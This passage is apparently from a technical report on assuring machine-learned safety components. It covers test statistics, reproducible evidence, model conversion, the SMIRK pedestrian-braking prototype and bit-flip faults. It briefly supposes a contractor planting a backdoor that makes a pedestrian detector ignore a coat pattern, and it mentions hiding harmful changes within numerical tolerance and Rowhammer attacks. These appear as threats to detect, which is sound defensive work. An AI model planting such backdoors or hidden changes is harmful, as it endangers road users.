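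### The operational profile

A frozen network can have a failure probability even though it always gives the same output for the same image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the network's errors are systematic and that the randomness comes from which images it receives. The failure rate therefore depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the network.

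Engineers call this mix the operational profile, which states how often each kind of input occurs in use. In the earlier example, 10% of the pedestrians were crossing at night, and both networks missed 3% overall. If 30% of the pedestrians on the car's actual routes cross at night, the network that is weak in the dark misses about 5.7% of them. The other network misses 3% under either profile.

Weighting also lets a team fill its test with hard cases, as AMLAS recommends, and still estimate performance in ordinary traffic. The team measures the miss rate in each condition and weights it by how often that condition occurs. This works only if the team has divided the data by the conditions that affect the miss rate, and these can be hard to identify. Werling and colleagues demonstrate the difficulty with artificial data on how far away a sensor detects another vehicle. In 100 simulated trials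 that changed one factor at a time, the other vehicle's angle seemed to have no effect. In 96 trials that covered every combination of four factors, the angle had an effect that depended on the test car's speed. They had generated the data from a known formula, so they could confirm that the second result was right.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, build the profile into their measure of reliability, the probability of misclassification per random input. In principle, it is the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong. Since nobody can list all possible images, the method estimates this sum from a data set:

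1. The team estimates the operational profile from how densely the data cluster in different regions of the input space.
2. Around each data point, it considers many slightly altered versions of the input and estimates how often the network still gives the correct answer.
3. It combines these local error rates, weighted by the profile, into an overall estimate with a confidence bound.

An ordinary test records only whether the network got each image right. This method also penalises a network that gets an image right but fails on half of that image's near neighbours. It compares the answers with the correct label because a classifier that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly consistent but useless.

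A slightly altered image can keep the original's label, so nobody has to label it by hand. Dong and colleagues base this on an earlier finding that, in real image data sets, images with different correct labels differed by much more than the small changes researchers usually test.

The method makes good use of limited data, but gaps in the data carry over into its result. The data may even be the set the developers used to train the network. If they contain no snow, the estimated profile gives snow almost no weight, and the result does not show the network's weakness in snow. Small changes to pixel values are also a poor substitute for the differences that matter on a road. For example, an image of the same woman in a different coat is far from the original in pixel space. Dong and colleagues tried the method on synthetic and benchmark data and on underwater and ground robots, whose surroundings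 are simpler than a city street.

### Fresh test data

A test set becomes less informative each time developers use its results to make a decision. For example, they might train 20 versions of the detector, each of which would find 97% of pedestrians in the long run, and test them on images of 1,000 people against a requirement of 98%. Any one version has about a 3% chance of reaching 98% by luck, but if their results are independent, the chance that at least one does is nearly half. If the developers then select the best version and report its score, that score is exactly repeatable on the same images but would probably fall to about 97% on new ones.

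Versions of one network tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces this effect. Developers can increase it by studying the missed pedestrians and collecting training images that resemble them. The detector may then improve on those 1,000 people much more than on anyone else.

TRUSTIFAI is a joint venture that grew out of work by the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA with Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg. According to TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), its audit catalogue has been in development since 2019, and the central idea is "functional trustworthiness". *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) requires the developer to define the application domain statistically and set minimum performance requirements according to the risk. The final model then has to be tested on independent random samples. Defining the domain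 is essential because a sample is random only with respect to a stated population.

TÜV AUSTRIA describes such tests on newly sampled data as reproducible evidence, in a looser sense than getting the same output when a program is rerun. Two auditors who each draw a fresh sample of 1,000 pedestrians will get different scores for the same detector, and a gap of up to 1.5 percentage points would be normal. If their scores agree within that margin, they have learned more than they could from two bit-identical runs on old images.

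The demand for fresh samples is sound but hard to meet for rare dangers. A random sample of ordinary traffic contains hardly any children who run out from behind a van at night. To claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for such children, a team needs 3,000 independent encounters, so it has to seek out or stage them.

Outsiders also cannot judge how strictly auditors apply the rule. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) notes that the full catalogue is not public and that the approach initially focused on applications with low potential risk.

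### Subjective logic: doubts as numbers

Herd and Burton use subjective logic, a method of reasoning with uncertain beliefs, to work out how doubts about test data affect a test score. For example, a team may have fresh data and a good score, but an auditor has found a few wrong labels and is not quite sure that the images represent conditions on the road.

An opinion in subjective logic has three parts that add up to 1: belief that a statement is true, disbelief, and uncertainty, which is the part not yet committed to either. A fourth number, the base rate, is the probability that one would assign without any evidence, often 0.5. If a test gives r passes and s failures, then

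- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

More evidence of either kind reduces the uncertainty. The estimated pass rate is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty, so a base rate of 0.5 adds half the uncertainty to the belief. Each opinion corresponds to a probability distribution, from which a program can calculate a 95% interval.

The team uses trust discounting to account for doubt about the evidence. It forms a second opinion about whether the evidence can be trusted, then multiplies the belief and disbelief in the original opinion by the belief in the second. The amount this removes is added to the original opinion's uncertainty.

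A larger example from the same researchers starts with 39,800 passes and 200 failures, which is 99.5% recall (the share of real objects that the component finds) against a target of 98%. Someone then checks 1,000 labels and finds three wrong, which gives a belief in the labels of 997/1,002, or 0.995. The example also includes a belief of 0.99 that the test data are representative.

| What the opinion includes | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimated recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
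|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results alone | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
| Doubt about labels | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Doubt about representativeness as well | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

The estimate stays above the target throughout, but the lower end of the interval drops well below it. The test is no longer sufficient evidence for a safety case that needs 95% confidence in 98% recall, although the component's behaviour and test score are unchanged.

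The adjustment is in the right direction, but its exact figures are not very reliable. A test with only about 131 results would leave the same uncertainty of 0.015, so a 1% doubt about representativeness has cancelled nearly all the benefit of 40,000 results. Testing millions more images from the same source would not restore that benefit. The verdict depends on whether the assessor's belief in representativeness is 0.99 or 0.999, a difference that no expert can reliably judge. At 0.999, the lower end would be almost exactly 98%.

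Herd and Burton's own experiment has the same sensitivity. They trained a network on a public set of German traffic signs, and it recognised 470 of 480 construction signs, or 98%. The small number of signs alone put the lower end of the interval at 95.6%. The network's confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, meaning close to the actual outcomes, but a discount for the small remaining errors reduced the lower end to 94%, the highest figure Herd and Burton advise using. A further discount for incomplete test data reduced it to 91% if the data covered 99% of the specified conditions, and to 70% if they covered 90%.

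The calibration discount is questionable because any signs the network missed because of calibration errors are already among the ten failures. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to check how well such intervals reflect real statistical uncertainty.

Investigating a doubt directly, when a team can, is usually better than discounting for it. For example, the team can check whether the three wrong labels hid missed objects. Some doubts can't be quantified reliably. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* adopts a scale of uncertainty on which the lowest levels concern randomness and statistical confidence, and the next concerns the completeness of the evidence. At the highest level, people don't know enough about the structure of the situation to make a reliable quantitative statement. A hazard that nobody has thought of belongs at this level,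 so any figure an assessor gives for it, such as an uncertainty of 0.01, is a guess.

### Can redundancy reduce the amount of test data?

BMW addresses the approval trap by testing the parts of a well-designed system and calculating how often the whole will fail. Werling and colleagues describe the framework behind the development and approval of BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. Their opening example, which uses invented numbers, has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian, so one sensor alone can neither prevent braking by missing a pedestrian nor trigger it with a false alarm.

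In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's failure probability as the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two, so that a sensor with no failures yet is not given a probability of zero. The estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the failures are independent, the probability that a given pair of sensors misses the same pedestrian is the product of their failure probabilities. Adding the products for the three pairs, with a small correction for triple misses, gives about 1.1 failures per 100,000 encounters.

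If the team tested the car as a single unit, they would need about 91,000 failure-free encounters to reach that estimate with the same formula. Werling and colleagues round this to 100,000 and conclude that the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100. The saving can be even larger, since by the same reasoning 10,000 failure-free encounters for each sensor would replace a test of more than 33 million encounters.

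The arithmetic is correct, but most of the support for the result comes from assuming that the sensors' misses are independent. Even if no two sensors missed the same person in the 1,000 encounters, the 3/p rule shows only that joint misses occur in fewer than 0.3% of cases, a limit about 270 times the calculated rate.

Even a modest common cause can make two sensors fail together far more often than a calculation that assumes independence predicts. Suppose a radar and a lidar each miss 10% of stationary objects and 0.1% of all others, and that 1% of objects are stationary. Each sensor then misses about 0.2% of objects overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same object about 4 times in a million. The actual rate is about 101 in a million, even if the misses are independent within each group, because both sensors miss stationary objects much more often.

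Werling and colleagues use stationary objects, which both radar and lidar can confuse with the background, as an example of dependent failure. Their framework estimates each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous scenario, which would correct the calculation above. It also explicitly models shared influences such as rain, which shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the braking distance. To make failures less dependent, the team can use sensors that work on different physical principles and train their networks on separate data.

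These measures deal with the common causes that engineers have identified. For the rest, Werling and colleagues concede that dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures. Redundancy can greatly reduce the need for test driving, but a reduction by a factor of 100 depends on the sensors failing independently. A safety case that relies on that factor needs evidence of independence, such as test-track trials in conditions likely to make two sensors fail at once.

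### From a model's score to a hazard on the runway

A component's failure rate doesn't measure danger until someone works out how the system responds to the component's errors. Dong and colleagues give the example of a traffic-light classifier. Mistaking red for green may send the car into crossing traffic, while mistaking green for red mostly causes delay, but a single accuracy score counts both errors equally.

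The method starts with the hazard. A team of experts identifies how each possible deviation from the intended behaviour could lead to harm. Engineers then draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would cause the harmful event. After deciding how often that event may happen, they can use the tree to divide that allowed frequency among the components.

Pai does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in camera images. The warning only backs up pilots who are already watching for signs, so the safety assessment rates its loss as minor, which sets a limit of one failure per 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree allows the network to miss signs on 4 flights in 10,000. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to 2 misses per 10,000 signs.

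Setting an acceptable failure rate for software departs from current practice in civil aviation, where engineers set numerical failure targets for hardware but prescribe how carefully developers must work on software. If the same network had to stop the aircraft without a pilot's help, its failure could be more serious, so the acceptable rate would be lower even though the test score was the same.

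The limit applies to whole encounters with a sign, but developers usually score the network on single images. The system has time to examine 12 images as the aircraft approaches, and it confirms a sign once the network has detected it in enough of them, say six. If misses are independent from one image to the next, the network can miss the sign in 12% of images and the system will still overlook fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. But glare or dirt can hide a sign in all 12 images. If misses always occur together like this, the network can miss the sign in at most 0.02% of images to meet the same limit, a requirement 600 times stricter.

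A score for single images cannot show which of these cases is closer to the truth. The team has to test complete approaches to signs and count those in which the system gives no confirmation. By the 3/p rule, the team needs 15,000 independent approaches without a failure to support the limit with 95% confidence.

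## How can an assessor rerun the evidence, and must training be repeatable too?

An assessor who reads that a network found the "No Entry" sign on 15,000 approaches cannot tell from that number whether the team tested the released network, used the right images or counted correctly. The most direct check is to rerun the test. The assessor then needs everything that could change the result, which is much more than the program. Engineers disagree about whether the assessor also needs the means to retrain the network.

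### What to record

The table shows an invented record for a test in which the pedestrian detector found 9,700 of 10,000 people.

| Item | Entry | Why a rerun needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Network layout and weights, release 3.2 | A retrained version may miss different people |
| Test images | Version 7, with a list of every file | Someone may have added or removed images |
| Labels | Version 7b, with the instructions to labellers | A corrected box changes the score on the same image |
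| Code | The exact version that loads and resizes images and runs the network | Different resizing gives the network a different input |
| Libraries | Version numbers of all of them | They choose the order of addition |
| Hardware and settings | Chip type, driver, number format, batches of 16 | These also affect rounding |
| Seeds | One, for simulated camera noise | Different noise gives different images |
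| Scoring script | Counts boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 that overlap the true box by at least half | A looser rule turns misses into detections |
| Result and tolerance | 9,700 found; up to five people may change, all with confidence within 0.001 of 0.5 | Without a tolerance, nobody can say whether the rerun agreed |

This tolerance limits which answers may change as well as how many. If the detector found a man with a confidence of 0.9 in the original test but misses him in the rerun, rounding is an unlikely cause, even if the total is still 9,700. The record must therefore include the output for every image. For a simulator test, it must also include the simulator version, the scenario files and the results of every repeated run.

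Cryptographic hashes identify the exact version of each of these items. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of 256 binary digits. Changing one pixel in an image changes its fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. The team lists the fingerprints of all the items in a single file, hashes that file and records its fingerprint in the safety case. An assessor who receives the items years later can recalculate the fingerprints to check whether anything has changed.

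For a large image collection, the team can use a Merkle tree. The team hashes each image to get a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, is left. The assessor can check any one of 10,000 images against the root with at most 14 other fingerprints. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) apply hashing to the data for a network that helps an aircraft find the runway. They hash images and labels into a repository, where one image can have several labels, and log each change to the data the way engineers log changes to an aircraft part.

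Matching hashes show that the files are unchanged, but not that the labels are right or that anyone ran the test. Comparing hashes can also reveal a test image that someone copied into the training set, but it misses the next frame of the same video, because that frame has a different hash even though its content is almost the same.

There is little evidence of how well such records work in practice. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found that many of them proposed designs or prototypes for records, logs and monitoring, but fewer evaluated these in realistic production settings.

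### Forcing identical results

If a rerun gives bit-identical outputs, the assessor can compare one hash instead of 10,000 boxes. The easiest step towards this is to switch on the machine-learning library's deterministic settings. PyTorch, for example, then replaces operations whose order can vary, and stops with an error if it has no replacement. Yang and colleagues point out that PyTorch's guarantee covers only one release on one platform. Intel's oneMKL library guarantees identical results only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of threads stay the same.

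Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that an operation that gives the same bits on every run at one batch size can give different bits at another. The remedy is to rewrite the routines so that they perform the additions for each input in the same order in any batch. According to Yang and colleagues, this reduced matrix-multiplication speed by about 20% compared with NVIDIA's own library.

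That figure is probably close to an upper limit for current methods of this kind. Yang and colleagues enforced a fixed order in a compiler, and 19 of 27 summing routines came within 10% of their unrestricted speed, while five ran faster. They also cite a report that DeepSeek-V4's fixed-order multiplication matches or beats a standard method in most major cases. On a test bench, even a 20% loss of speed would only lengthen a one-hour test to 75 minutes.

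An assessor whose chip differs from the developer's may get different results, even if the developer fixed the order of additions on their own chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library of reproducible operators that add numbers in the same order on different GPUs. The alternative is to emulate the original chip, as Badash and colleagues do for matrix multiplication. This requires no change to the developer's original run.

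| Method | Reported cost | What can still change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic library settings | Varies; in oneMKL, fixing the instruction type can more than halve the speed | A new release or another platform |
| Fixed order for every batch size | About 20% of matrix-multiplication speed, less in newer work | Another chip or software version |
| Reproducible operators | Under 30% extra time for large matrix multiplications, about 60% for a small language model | Any operation missing from the library |
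| Emulation on an ordinary processor | Almost none for the original run, but the rerun is slow | Operations other than matrix multiplication; the assessor must also know the original chip |

Whether bit-identical results are worth this trouble depends on how far the assessor trusts the developer. Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could hide harmful changes within a numerical tolerance. If the developer is cooperative and the assessor needs to check whether the detector finds 97% of pedestrians, a tolerance with a record of every image is enough.

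### The case for freezing the model

A safety case concerns the network in the car, which is stored as a file. As with hardware, what matters is how the finished item performs. For certification, Durand and colleagues ask the developer to keep at least the certification data set and whatever is needed to build the model, including its architecture, weights and hyperparameters (settings the developers choose rather than fit to data). They argue that these are enough for an assessor to build the model and verify that it passes its tests.

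Other proposals from aviation similarly separate training from the software process. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) treats training as part of the design of the wider system. Software engineers then receive the trained network and use its arithmetic as their detailed requirements. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) omits the learning rate and loss function from the network description given to software engineers, because neither affects what the trained network calculates.

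Supporters of this view can add that repeatable training is not evidence of safety, since a team that trains on badly labelled images can get the same bad network every time. Exact retraining also requires the assessor to have all the training data and a lot of computing power, and many developers start from a network that a large company trained on expensive equipment. Durand and colleagues recommend the same records for those networks, but concede that the records would make them reproducible only in theory.

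### The case for repeatable training

Nobody can tell what a network will do by reading its weights, and tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. Suppose a contractor has planted a backdoor that makes the detector ignore anyone with a particular pattern on their coat. Random test images would almost never contain that pattern. If an assessor inspects the training data, retrains the network and gets exactly the same weights, then the inspected data and the training program are enough to produce the network, and it is no longer plausible that the contractor used a secret batch of extra images.

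The same check gives strong evidence that the developers kept the test images out of the training set. Without it, an assessor would have to rely on the developers' records. It would not show how many other networks they trained and discarded after seeing the test scores. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) also covers origins, tracking how its example network was built and all the data used for it.

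Exact retraining used to require the same type of chip, but Srivastava and colleagues removed this requirement for networks of moderate size. In their method, the developer and the assessor both calculate with more digits than they need and round after each intermediate step, which removes most of the differences between chips. But if one chip calculates 2.4999 and the other 2.5001, rounding to a whole number gives 2 on one and 3 on the other. The developer therefore logs the direction of rounding for values near a rounding boundary, and the assessor rounds them the same way. With this log, three types of GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Both models are larger than SMIRK's detector, which has about 7.5 million parameters.

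If the weights still differ, the parties can locate the cause without asking a judge to repeat the whole training. Each party saves checkpoints of its weights at intervals and hashes them into a Merkle tree. The parties compare hashes from the root down until they find a checkpoint where their weights match, followed immediately by one where they differ. The judge then repeats only the training between those two checkpoints. Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute further, to a single operation within one training step. If the parties save 20 checkpoints in each round of narrowing, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training to find that operation. With a cryptographic proof of correct training, the assessor would not need to retrain at all, but producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself.

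### Retraining after a fault

Suppose the detector in service misses road workers, and its developers add 2,000 images of road workers to the training set. Under the frozen-model approach, they treat the retrained network as a new component and test all of it again. If their training is repeatable, they can first rebuild the old network to confirm that their records are complete, then change only the images.

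Both approaches require a full retest, because retraining can also change which other people the network misses. Repeatable training is more useful for diagnosis. The team can train several networks on the old data and several on the new, using the same seeds for both, and check whether the improvement is larger than the usual variation between networks.

For most releases, the frozen file is enough to check the test results, and the team should keep the training records in case a fault appears. Exact retraining is worth the effort when the assessor has reason to doubt where the weights came from, for example because another company trained the network.

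### SMIRK

SMIRK shows how far a team can open its evidence to outsiders. Its radar searches for objects on a collision course. When one is less than four seconds away, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to its detector, a standard YOLOv5s network that Borg and colleagues trained from scratch. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data. SMIRK then checks the detection against simple rules, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground. If both checks pass, the car brakes with full force.

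The monitor checks for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the component's training and test data. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then rebuilds it from them. Autoencoders usually rebuild familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects a detection if the mean squared difference between the original and the copy exceeds 0.004. When the researchers gave the autoencoder whole images, the background outweighed the object, so they gave it only the area around the detector's box. The monitor was also unreliable at close range, so SMIRK ignores its output for objects within 10 metres. Once the monitor rejects an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting that object in later frames.

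Scripts generated all the images in the Pro-SiVIC simulator, from 4,928 scenarios with people and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. The simulator offered only eight suitable human figures. The team used three for development, two for internal tests and three (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) for verification. Engineers who had not helped develop the network led the verification on 208,884 images.

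| Error | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 0.1% of images | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 7% of images | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |

The detector met the limit on false detections only with the monitor, but the monitor also made SMIRK miss nearly 18 times as many pedestrians at close range. Some of the "false detections" were pedestrians whose bounding boxes were badly placed, so braking would have been right.

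In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were of male pedestrians, and the only man in the verification images was the construction worker. No construction worker had appeared in the training images, so the monitor worked as intended when it rejected him as unfamiliar. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed him in more than 8% of the images where he was within 50 metres. That is above the 7% limit, although the average miss rate of 3.2% is well below it. The paper's log of erroneous behaviour covers partly hidden people, distant children and the monitor's weakness at close range, but not the high miss rate for the construction worker.

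Open evidence also lets readers resolve small discrepancies. One table in the paper lists 2,972 misses within 50 metres when the monitor is used, while two others list 2,927. The monitor removed 2,762 correct detections, and adding these to the original 165 misses gives 2,927.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK began to brake at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians. It still hit two people, who had started only 15 and 20 metres ahead of the car. It never braked for the shapes in the other 13 scenarios. Four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, and SMIRK also braked for him in four copies with slightly altered settings. These eight runs offer little reassurance, because even eight independent encounters without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 31%.

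All these results apply to a simulated rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

Outsiders can obtain the weights, the 185 GB of images and the test reports. RISE, a Swedish research institute, maintains the code repository, which has commands for generating data and for training and testing the networks. The command that evaluates the detector requires a data folder, a weights file and a confidence threshold; the batch size is optional. In the repository's introduction, RISE promises further instructions on reproducing the results. Repeating the braking tests also requires the commercial simulator, and the software uses Python 3.7, which Python's developers stopped supporting in 2023.

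Even storing the evidence was difficult. GitHub, which hosts the code, recommends keeping repositories below 5 GB, and none of the project's partners volunteered to store the images long term. After lengthy negotiations, the non-profit AI Sweden agreed to store them.

*SMIRK*, a separate paper on the software by Socha, Borg and Henriksson, offers the system to other researchers for work on testing and requirements. Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites both SMIRK papers, but citing them does not verify their numbers.

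### Confidential evidence

Openness caused problems even for SMIRK, a research prototype that nobody intended to sell. Borg and colleagues found that companies were very reluctant to be associated with anything that might suggest liability, and that legal discussions could stall a project completely. The team removed most information about which partner had done what, and accepted that this weakened the study's validity.

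Commercial developers have more to protect. Road images show faces and number plates, competitors could copy the weights, and a test set loses much of its value once developers can train on it. An assessor can still rerun the test on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, and the developer can publish only the hashes of the files. If the evidence later comes before a court, the court can use the hashes to check whether the files are the ones the assessor used.

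Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models face a similar problem, because publishing a test for dangerous abilities could help people misuse the models. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, base the strength of the safety claims it allows on how much of the evidence reviewers can access. Public evidence could support an ordinary empirical claim, and evidence open only to a confidential panel could support a strong but qualified one. If confidential review is also impossible, authors could mention a result as context but could not use it to justify releasing a model. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) already awards badges that can recognise material reviewers have examined but the public cannot see. The proposal would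 bind only authors who submit to NeurIPS, so a company could avoid it by publishing elsewhere.

The principle also applies to safety cases. If the maker of a pedestrian detector doesn't let outsiders rerun its tests, a score of 97% may explain why the company chose that network, but it only weakly supports a claim that the car is safe.

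## Is the model in the product the one that was tested?

When an assessor reruns a developer's test, the network usually runs on a powerful computer like the one that trained it. The car has a smaller and cheaper processor, so the developers convert the tested network into a different program, often one that uses less precise numbers. The converted copy stays in the car for years, during which radiation, wear or an attacker can alter it. The test evidence applies to the car only if the conversion preserved the network's behaviour and nothing has altered the copy since.

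### From the training computer to the product

An exporter first translates the network from the training software into an exchange format such as ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which lists the network's operations, the connections between them and the weights. A code generator then writes a program from the exported file, usually in C, and a compiler translates the program for the product's chip. Any of these tools can change the network's outputs. For example, the code generator may use a different approximation for exponentials, and the compiler may change how the chip rounds intermediate results.

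Developers also often quantise the network, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits. *SANAI* (Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-bit scheme in which each weight becomes a whole number of steps between −128 and 127. The step is the size of the largest weight in a group divided by 127. If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005. A weight of 0.0123 is then 2.46 steps, which rounds to 2, so the network uses 0.010. Rounding moves no weight by more than half a step, but this one loses almost a fifth of its value. Nobody can tell from the weights alone how thousands of such changes will combine, so the team has to measure the effect on the outputs.

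The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to document every transformation between the training computer and the aircraft, and to show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer), a comparison of European and American policy, adds that engineers have to check the installed model's fidelity after integration, because tests of isolated hardware or software items cannot establish it. If they later change the processor or the compiler, they have to work out which evidence still holds.

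In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) similarly ask for separate evidence on the trained model and its executable equivalent. They define the component as the model plus the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. That code needs checking too, because even a perfect copy of the pedestrian detector will perform badly if the car's camera software delivers the red and blue channels in the opposite order from the training images.

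### The W-shaped life cycle

Engineers traditionally draw the development of aircraft software as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code, and up the other from tests of small parts to tests of the whole system. For learned components, EASA's guidance and the aviation standard ED-324 join two Vs into a W. In the first V, data scientists specify, train and verify the model. In the second, software and hardware engineers build it into the aircraft and verify the result.

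ED-324 places a machine-learning model description where the two Vs meet. The software engineers use it as their specification, so it has to be unambiguous. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, by Valot and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguishes four levels of detail:

| Level | What the description fixes |
|---|---|
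| 0 | The mathematics, in ideal numbers |
| 1 | The number formats, and what happens when a result does not fit (in 8-bit integers, 127 + 1 is too large) |
| 2 | The order of every elementary operation, and the approximations for functions such as exponentials |
| 3 | How the chip carries out each operation, including where it rounds |

Two programs that match at level 3 give bit-identical outputs. ONNX specifies level 0, with some gaps, and part of level 1. It records the number formats but not what should happen when a result is too large for its format. A working group is writing a stricter version for safety-related uses.

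More detail makes the installed model agree more closely with the trained one, but it takes more work. To reach level 3, engineers would have to reverse-engineer the training software and repeat much of that work for each new version. They could instead repeat all the verification from the first V on the aircraft's computer. Valot and colleagues propose a middle course that lets the two models differ by a small amount that the engineers have shown to be harmless.

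### How much may the installed model differ?

The method assumes that the designers have chosen a measure of error and a limit for it. It then has four steps:

1. The designers state the accuracy limit, R, which the installed model must also meet.
2. They score the trained model against the ground truth and check that it beats the limit by a margin, g, which they keep in reserve for the conversion.
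3. They calculate ε, the largest difference between the trained and installed models' outputs that cannot use up more than g.
4. The software engineers run the installed model on a set of inputs and check that no output differs from the trained model's output by more than ε.

The calculation of ε is simplest for the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of sign. For input number i, let eᵢ be the trained model's error and dᵢ the difference between the installed and trained outputs. The installed model's error is then eᵢ + dᵢ. The size of a sum is never greater than the sum of the sizes, so

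|eᵢ + dᵢ| ≤ |eᵢ| + |dᵢ| ≤ |eᵢ| + ε.

Averaging over all inputs shows that the installed model's mean absolute error is at most the trained model's plus ε, so the reserve g equals ε. If the error limit is 0.070 and the trained model's error is 0.053, the permitted difference is 0.070 − 0.053 = 0.017.

No such formula exists for a detector like the one in the car, so the team tries several values of ε. For each value, it moves the edges of every predicted box by ε in the most harmful direction and scores the result by counting how many boxes still overlap the true ones sufficiently. From the table of scores, the team takes the largest ε that keeps the score above its limit.

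### The aircraft-weight estimator

Valot and colleagues tried the method on a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight from 20 measurements taken at each of 16 moments. The designers had set limits on eight measures of error, and the team used 4,288 test samples to calculate a separate ε for each. The tightest ε, 0.008, came from R², the share of the variation in the true values that the model accounts for. The trained model had an R² of 0.841, and the minimum allowed was 0.83.

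| Installed version | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on the avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (BF16) | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | No |

The 32-bit version, the only one in the table that ran on the avionics processor, passed with a difference more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. None of the code generators that the team considered supported the network's main operation, so the engineers rebuilt the network by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software, and generated the C code from that. The small difference is reassuring because a significant mistake in the rebuilding would probably have produced a much larger one.

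The other versions ran on an ordinary server. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits per number, but FP16 has three more bits of precision, so the number of bits alone does not predict whether a format will pass. A version that fails may still be accurate enough, because the check uses the worst difference while most of the limits apply to averages. The team would then have to score that version against the ground truth.

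For R², the published formula does not cover the worst case. It bounds the combined effect of eᵢ and dᵢ using the trained model's bias, 0.017, in which positive and negative errors partly cancel. If the conversion enlarged every error, whatever its sign, the formula would need the mean absolute error, 0.053, instead. The permitted difference would then be about 0.003 rather than 0.008, and FP16 would be borderline. The 32-bit version would still pass easily.

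The experiment showed agreement on the test inputs but did not prove it for all inputs. If the 4,288 samples were independent and representative, the 3/p rule would allow the team to claim, with 95% confidence, that the installed model exceeds ε on fewer than 0.07% of inputs. Valot and colleagues doubt that the test set is always sufficient or appropriate for checking an implementation, and suggest future work to prove the bound or limit the probability of exceeding it. Engineers can already test more widely with unlabelled inputs, including extreme values that might cause an overflow, because the fourth step needs only the trained model's outputs.

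### Faults in memory and processors

Hardware faults can change the network even after the right one is installed in the product. Low supply voltage, ageing and radiation can flip bits in memory from 0 to 1 or back. An attacker can also flip bits using Rowhammer, a technique that accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the 8-bit example, the weight of 0.010 is stored as 2. Flipping its lowest bit gives 3, or 0.015, while flipping its sign bit gives −126, or −0.63. In 32-bit floating point, flipping the highest bit of the exponent can turn 0.01 into a number with 37 digits.

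In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how bit flips affect a whole car. They ran OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in the CARLA simulator and flipped two bits in OpenPilot's main neural network. In each 60-second run, the car followed another vehicle round a bend, towards an intersection or up to an obstacle, or followed it while a third car cut in.

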